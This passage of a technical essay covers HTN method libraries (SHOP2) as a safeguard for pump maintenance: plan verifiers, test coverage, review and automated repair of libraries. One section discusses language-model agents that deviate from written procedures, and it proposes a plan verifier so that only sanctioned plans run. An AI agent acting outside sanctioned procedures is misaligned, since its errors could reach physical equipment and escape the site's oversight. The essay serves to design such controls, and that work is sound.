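The researchers deleted all learned methods after each problem, so the experiments show the effects of reusing an answer within one plan, but not of letting such methods build up in a library for months. An organisation that kept learned methods would need to decide who reviews them and when.

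### Agents that are told to follow procedures

An organisation can also give a language-model agent its written procedures and tell it to follow them. This gives up the most of the guarantee, because the agent can take any action its tools allow. The organisation can then only estimate how often the agent will follow the procedures. If it followed them in 99 percent of jobs, a site with 1,000 jobs a year could expect deviations in about ten. Test results might also be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in unusual situations, such as when a pump fails mid-job.

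The work on search heuristics shows how often language models can fail to follow explicit instructions. The prompt specified how PyTrich would call each program, but 286 of the 928 candidates (31 percent) had a constructor that needed an argument PyTrich did not supply. Among the 81 programs that loaded but solved nothing, the most common mistake was to treat the state as a set, although the prompt explained that it was stored as bits. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced no usable program in five of the six domains where the researchers tried them.

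These rates can't be applied to maintenance procedures, because writing code for an unfamiliar interface is a different task. The researchers also used one prompt design throughout, which may have suited some models badly. The models' mistakes did little harm because software tested each program before the researchers relied on it. An agent that acts directly on a written manual has no such test, so its mistakes can reach the pumps.

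A site can restore the full guarantee by requiring the agent to submit a complete plan, ideally with a decomposition record, and running a plan verifier on it before executing any step. The site would then carry out only sanctioned plans, even if the agent is unreliable, and the agent's mistakes would result in rejected plans.

Checking actions against the library is harder if the agent chooses each one only after seeing the result of the last. Before each action, the checker would have to establish that at least one approved plan begins with the steps already taken, followed by the proposed one, which means solving an HTN planning problem at every step. If it checked only that the steps so far match the beginning of some method, the agent could isolate a pump and then find that no approved continuation can be executed.

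## How a library is reviewed and changed

A plan verifier can keep a planner or an agent within the library, but it accepts every plan the library allows. The guarantee therefore depends on how well people review the library's first version and every later change.

### What a reviewer has to read

SHOP2's plans depend on much besides its methods, as the ZenoTravel library printed in Nau and colleagues' 2003 paper shows.

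The library's operator for flying a plane subtracts the fuel that the flight uses, but does not test whether the plane has enough. The library is safe in this respect only because the one method that calls the operator includes that test. If an author added another method that called the operator without the test, a plane could take off with too little fuel, and its calculated fuel level would fall below zero. A reviewer who read only the new method would not notice the problem.

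Rules of inference need the same attention, because SHOP2 treats "not x" as true whenever it cannot prove x. Suppose service-one-pump requires that no safety system depend on the pump it selects, and a rule infers dependence from a list of pipe connections. If the list omits the pipe from pump B to the sprinklers, SHOP2 cannot prove the sprinklers depend on B, so it may choose B. Omitting a fact needed to prove x can therefore allow plans that the library was meant to rule out, whereas omitting a method prevents SHOP2 from planning a job.

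Bookkeeping operators can be even more dangerous. In the ZenoTravel library, !!assert adds any atoms that a method gives it, and !!ra deletes one list of atoms and adds another. Neither has preconditions. The library uses them for harmless notes such as a plane's next destination, but they can change any part of the calculated state. At the pump site, a method could assert running(C) just before isolate(A). The condition that another pump must be running would then hold in the model even though pump C was idle, and the proof that at least one pump is always running would no longer apply to the real pumps. A site can avoid this by fixing which atoms each bookkeeping operator may change.

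The rules that rank a method's options affect which approved plan SHOP2 returns. In ZenoTravel, the ranking depends on the problem's weights for time and fuel, which a bookkeeping operator copies into global variables of the programming language, so someone who reads only the ranking rule cannot tell which plane it ranks first.

Finally, a method library may call external code. Nau and colleagues write that they could in principle have written the shortest-path calculations for the 2002 competition as methods, but they called a graph-algorithm library because external functions ran faster and let them use existing code. A site that relies on review then has to approve a particular version of the external code, and any data it reads, along with the method library.

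A reviewer also needs to know why a step is there. AHEAD, a US Naval Research Laboratory project, used SHOP2 to help analysts evaluate hypotheses about terrorist threats. Nau and colleagues report that individual actions in AHEAD carried notes explaining their function. A note on the flush operator about caustic residue would have warned the engineer who wrote the urgent servicing method without a flush.

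### How much testing can cover

The best figures on testing come from research on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) counted the paths an agent can take through a goal-plan tree, where each goal branches into the recipes that can achieve it and each recipe into its sub-goals. Goals and recipes correspond closely to compound tasks and methods in HTN planning.

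Their calculation assumes a regular tree with four parameters:

- j, the number of applicable recipes for each goal
- k, the number of sub-goals in each recipe
- d, the number of layers of goals
- ℓ, the number of actions before, between and after the sub-goals

If every action succeeds, the agent picks one of j recipes for a goal and then has to achieve all k of its sub-goals. The number of paths for a goal is therefore j times the number for a sub-goal raised to the power k. With j = k = 2, a goal has 2 paths at depth one, 2 × 2² = 8 at depth two, and 2 × 8² = 128 at depth three. The general formula, for k greater than 1, is

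j^((k^d − 1)/(k − 1))

Most BDI systems also handle failure by trying another recipe. Suppose the pump site has two recipes for servicing pump A, the usual three steps and a four-step version that starts pump C first. If nothing fails, there are two paths. If any step may fail and the agent then switches to the other recipe, there are 9 ways to succeed and 24 ways to fail. Some of these paths could not happen, because the count ignores preconditions. For example, if servicing failed after the agent had isolated pump A, the agent would switch to the four-step recipe and start C, but it could not then isolate A because A would already be isolated.

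Failure handling has a very large effect in larger trees. The table gives Winikoff and Cranefield's figures for successful paths, with ℓ = 1. The last column, from Winikoff's later paper *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (2017), gives the number of tests needed to use every branch of the program at least once when failure handling is included.

| j | k | d | Actions in the tree | Successful paths, no failure handling | Successful paths with failure handling | Tests to cover every branch |
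|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 128 | 6.33 × 10¹² | 141 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 363 | 1,594,323 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 6,391 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 776 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 1,585 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 627 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ | 10,777 |

Failure handling is still worth having. If each action has a 5 percent chance of failing, an agent with the second tree fails 72 percent of the time without failure handling and 0.81 percent of the time with it. But nobody can test all the paths by which the agent recovers. A tester could start with those that involve few failures. A smaller tree, with j = k = d = 2, has 2,946 paths, counting both successful and unsuccessful ones, and only 80 of them contain at most one failed action.

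Covering every branch is feasible, but Winikoff stresses that testers generally regard it as a minimum. Winikoff and Cranefield counted whole paths because a recipe that works when an agent runs it first may not work after another recipe has failed halfway.

The huge figures for failure handling do not apply to a planner that finishes planning before anyone acts. When SHOP2 abandons a method halfway, it restores the earlier state and leaves the abandoned steps out of the plan. The column without failure handling is a better guide. It gives the number of ways a totally ordered library of the same shape could decompose its top-level task if no precondition ruled any of them out. In a partially ordered library, steps can also be interleaved, so the total can be much larger.

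Recovery paths also matter once work has begun. If pump B trips while pump A is isolated and staff ask for a new plan, the planner starts from a state that depends on what the crew has already done. Tests that always start with every pump working will not cover this case.

Branch coverage does carry over to method libraries, but complete coverage can still miss faults, as it can in ordinary programs. SHOP2 can print a message whenever the planner enters or leaves a chosen part of the library, so a tester can see which parts a set of tests has used. At the pump site, a single test of service-pump(A) achieves complete coverage because it uses the only method and all three of its steps. Yet 18 of the 20 plans for the two unordered jobs leave no pump running.

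### Review by example plans

Engineers who find methods hard to read can often tell whether a particular plan is acceptable. They can therefore review a library by listing plans it must allow and plans it must exclude. A program then checks each plan against the library and reports any that are wrongly allowed or excluded. For the pumps, the allowed list might contain the four-step job with a flush, and the excluded list might contain the same job without one. Each example has to include the tasks and the initial state, because whether the library allows a plan depends on both.

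When the library fails some of these tests, a program can also search for a repair. In *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?*, Lin and Bercher (2023) study how difficult this is. Their repairs can add an action to a method, delete one, or add or remove an ordering constraint between actions. If the tests include only a list of allowed plans, adding ordering constraints is pointless because it can never make another plan derivable. They do not consider changes to operators, and their methods have no preconditions.

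They found three separate causes of difficulty:

1. The program has to find out which decomposition could lead to each allowed plan.
2. It has to match the tasks at the bottom of that decomposition to the steps of the plan.
3. It has to decide which method should receive a missing action.

A program that repairs a library may have to choose which method should get a missing step. Suppose servicing and inspection both begin with the compound task prepare(p), whose method isolates the pump, and an allowed servicing plan contains a flush that no method includes. The program could add the flush to the method for prepare(p) or to the servicing method. Adding it to the method for prepare(p) would also put a flush in every inspection, which might rule out an allowed plan. When several steps are missing and many tasks share the same methods, each choice can affect the others.

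| What the reviewer supplies | Complexity of deciding whether a repair exists |
|---|---|
| allowed plans | NP-complete |
| allowed plans and their decompositions | NP-complete |
| allowed plans, decompositions and matching of tasks to steps; repairs may add actions | NP-complete |
| the same, but repairs may not add actions | polynomial |
| allowed and refused plans | NP-hard, and in Σ₂ᵖ |

The first two results hold even if the only permitted repair is to remove ordering constraints. Checking whether the plans are allowed once all those constraints are removed is itself NP-complete.

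Lin and Bercher prove that repairing a library when some plans must be refused is in the class Σ₂ᵖ and is at least as hard as any problem in NP, which leaves its exact difficulty open. Σ₂ᵖ probably contains harder problems than NP does. It covers problems that a program could solve by guessing an answer and checking it in polynomial time, if it could also get instant answers to NP questions. Refused plans call for such answers because the program has to confirm that the repaired library offers no derivation of them, and there may be no short proof of that.

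### Repairs that pass every test

A repair can satisfy both lists and still be a bad one. Suppose the tasks are service-pump(A) and service-pump(B) in no fixed order. The reviewer allows the plan that finishes pump A before starting on pump B, and refuses the one that begins by isolating both. In a grounded model each pump has its own copy of the method, and a program could meet both demands by moving a single step:

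```
service-pump(A)   isolate(A), service(A)
service-pump(B)   restore(A), isolate(B), service(B), restore(B)
```

Pump A must be isolated while it is serviced, so service(A) must come before restore(A), which comes before isolate(B). Only the allowed plan now remains. But if a supervisor later requests service-pump(A) alone, the crew will leave pump A cut off from the line. A sensible repair would put a condition on the isolate operator, but Lin and Bercher don't consider that kind of change. Further examples with different task lists would expose the fault if someone thinks to include a job on pump A alone.

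Lin, Höller and Bercher presented the first repair tool for hierarchical libraries in *Modeling Assistance for Hierarchical Planning*. Given a faulty library and a plan that it wrongly rejects, the tool looks for missing actions by turning the repair into a new planning problem. For totally ordered libraries this is indirect, because planning is EXPTIME-complete and the repair itself is only NP-complete. Lutalo and Bercher, in *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, translate the repair into a problem about grammars and use a language model for support. Both tools start from a plan that the library should allow, but a site that uses its library as a safeguard also needs help with plans that the library should refuse.

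Research on non-hierarchical models suggests how well automatic repairs match the model author's intent. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, compared language models with a conventional program that finds the smallest set of changes consistent with all the allowed and refused plans. They tested both on 12 domains whose operators had been damaged by randomly adding and deleting preconditions and effects.

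| Repair method | Proposed changes that were correct | Damage found | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| conventional program | 69% | 41% | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without the example plans | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the example plans | 85% | 83% | 92% |

The conventional program passed every test but found less than half of the damage. It ignores the names of actions and conditions, and when several repairs are equally small it picks one arbitrarily. The language models could use the names to infer what an operator was meant to do, but they failed some of the tests, and GLM 5.2 passed only 6 percent in one domain. These results come from one run per domain, and Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out a domain whose names were designed to mislead. An obvious way to combine the two methods is to have a language model propose repairs and a program reject any that fail a test. A person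 would still have to read the repairs that pass, since the pump repair above would be one of them.

### What a change adds and removes

In the pure formalism, adding a method can only add to the set of sanctioned plans, because every earlier derivation is still possible and the operators haven't changed. A reviewer therefore cannot correct a dangerous method by adding a better one beside it.

SHOP2 also allows steps to be added as a new clause in an existing method. Each clause has its own precondition and subtasks. SHOP2 uses the first clause whose precondition holds and ignores the rest, as in an if-then-else, so a new clause can prevent the ones after it from being used.

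The difference is large even at the pump site. Suppose an engineer wants crews to start pump C, if it is off, before they isolate a pump. The new steps are start(C), isolate(p), service(p) and restore(p), and their precondition is that p is running and C is off. The table shows how the two unordered jobs on pumps A and B turn out, with the original operators, depending on where the engineer puts these steps.

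| Where the new steps go | Plans for the two jobs | Plans that leave no pump running |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere (the original library) | 20 | 18 |
| in a separate method | 70 | 18 |
| in a new clause before the existing one | 20 | 0 |
| in a new clause after the existing one | 20 | 18 |

A separate method adds 50 new plans to the original 20. The step start(C) can belong to the job on A or the job on B, and each case allows 35 orders. The 20 orders that begin with start(C) are counted in both cases, so there are 35 + 35 − 20 = 50 different new plans. All 50 are safe, but the library still allows the 18 dangerous plans.

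If the new clause comes first, SHOP2 has to start pump C for whichever job it begins with. C is then running when SHOP2 gets to the other job, so it uses the original clause. Every plan begins with start(C), followed by one of the 20 original orders, and at least one pump runs throughout. SHOP2 can no longer produce any of the original plans, including the two safe ones that left pump C off. If the new clause comes last, the plans stay the same, because the original clause applies to every running pump and SHOP2 never reaches the new one.

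The same reasoning gives a reviewer a rough guide to other changes:

| Change | Can it add plans? | Can it remove plans? |
|---|---|---|
| add a separate method | yes | no |
| delete a separate method | no | yes |
| remove an ordering constraint | yes | no |
| add an ordering constraint | no | yes |
| add a clause at the end of a method | yes | no |
| add a clause before an existing one | yes | yes |
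| add a step to a method | yes | yes |
| change an operator's effects, a rule of inference or external code | yes | yes |
| change how a method ranks its options | no | no |

A new rule of inference can remove plans by making a negated condition false, or by making an earlier clause apply in place of a later one. If a change can only remove plans, the reviewer only has to check for jobs that the planner can no longer do, not for new dangers. Even a change that removes no plans can affect familiar jobs, because SHOP2 returns the first plan it finds, which may now be a new one.

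### Comparing two versions of a library

After a change, the most useful thing to know would be whether the new library allows any plan that the old one did not. No program can answer this for every pair of libraries. The likeness between methods and grammar rules gives a short proof:

1. Take any two context-free grammars. Turn their rules into methods and their words into actions without preconditions or effects, so that every derivable sequence is executable.
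2. In the old library, give the task "job" one method, which leads to the start symbol of the first grammar.
3. In the new library, add a second method for "job", which leads to the start symbol of the second grammar.

The new library allows an additional plan exactly when the second grammar produces a sentence that the first does not. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of context-free grammars, which is a standard result in formal language theory.

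That result is closely related to the one used to prove HTN planning undecidable, which is that no algorithm can always tell whether two grammars have a sentence in common. This holds even for deterministic grammars, a restricted class. For any deterministic grammar, one can construct a complement, a grammar that produces exactly the word strings the original does not. Two deterministic grammars therefore have no sentence in common exactly when the second's complement produces everything the first does. An algorithm that could always tell whether one grammar produces everything another does could thus decide whether two deterministic grammars share a sentence, which no algorithm can always do.

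The libraries in this proof are totally ordered and differ by a single method. Total order makes it decidable whether a library allows a forbidden outcome, but not whether one version allows more than another.

If no task can lead back to itself, as in the pump library, the comparison is possible in principle, because each version allows only finitely many plans for a given problem. For other libraries, a program can compare all plans up to a certain length, which will find short new plans but miss longer ones.

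A site can also leave the comparison until the planner produces a plan. If the site only added methods, any plan that the old library did not allow must use at least one new method, and the decomposition record shows which methods the planner used. A person could read every plan that uses a new method until the site has enough experience with such methods. A verifier could reduce this reading by first checking each plan against the old library, which may also allow a plan that the planner built with a new method. For a grounded, totally ordered library, this check takes polynomial time. If an operator, a rule of inference or external code has changed, the method names aren't enough, and the verifier has to check each plan against the complete old version.

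Before using the new version, the site can rerun the allowed and refused examples and compare the calculated effects of each compound task in the old and new versions. A task that no longer guarantees running(A) needs attention, even if every example still gives the right result.

### Libraries written by language models

Language models could reduce the work of writing a library, but the published evidence is limited and comes from an old language model. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash write a classical and a hierarchical planning model for each of 2,270 problems described in English. Software then extracted each planning model from the answer, loaded it into a planner and searched for a plan.

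| Stage reached | Classical models | Hierarchical models |
|---|---|---|
| software could extract the model | 757 (33%) | 903 (40%) |
| planner could load it | 461 (20%) | 30 (1.3%) |
| planner found a plan | 401 (18%) | 17 (0.75%) |

The comparison disadvantages the hierarchical models. The descriptions listed all the actions and their conditions but no procedures, so the language model had to invent the tasks and methods. An engineer with a maintenance manual would have given it much more information. Formatting also caused many of the failures. The software extracted none of the 600 hierarchical models in Blocksworld, but 423 of 600 in a domain called Mystery.

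Current models would probably do much better. In Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher's tests on damaged operators, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, found 38 percent of the damage without seeing the example plans, and GLM 5.2, released in June 2026, found 83 percent. That was a different task, with no methods, so the results suggest a trend but don't show how well a 2026 model would write a library.

Even with better syntax, a library would still need human review. Puerta-Merino and colleagues distinguish between errors that stop the software and errors that let the planner return a wrong plan. In one of their examples, a method for moving a block to the table lacks the step that unstacks it. The planner still finds a plan, just as SHOP2 did when the method for service-pump lacked restore. Comparing the result with a known correct plan does not reliably show whether the model is correct, because a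 different plan may be equally good and a faulty model may produce the right plan by coincidence.

They suggest building test sets that pair descriptions with correct HTN models, and running generated models in simulated environments. A correct model for comparison would help, but even then a program could not always establish that two libraries allow the same plans. If it could, it could also tell whether adding a method to a library allows any new plans.

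A procedure copied from experienced technicians can preserve an unexplained precaution such as the flush, but a language model that writes methods only from a description of the actions can't copy their practice. Reviewers of its library therefore have to check what each method leaves out as well as whether its steps are correct, and some of them need to have done the job.

### Who approves a library

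An organisation with written operating procedures may already have a way of approving them. The evacuation planning system HICAP drew on such procedures, but Nau and colleagues' account of it does not describe how anyone approved the methods or later changes to them. The account covers the supervision of plans more than the approval of libraries, so it provides little evidence about institutional practice.

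Approving a manual would not be enough, because somebody has to translate it into methods, and even experts can make mistakes in doing so, as SHOP's disqualification in 2000 showed. Manuals also leave some things to their readers' judgement. A page on servicing a pump needn't tell the crew not to isolate both pumps at once if every technician already knows this, but a planner will combine the two service jobs in any way the library allows.

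The pump site would therefore need at least two kinds of reviewer: someone who knows the pumps and can spot a missing flush, and someone who knows the planner and can spot a clause that SHOP2 will never reach. In their approval, they should list the exact versions of the methods, operators, rules of inference, ranking rules and external code that they reviewed.
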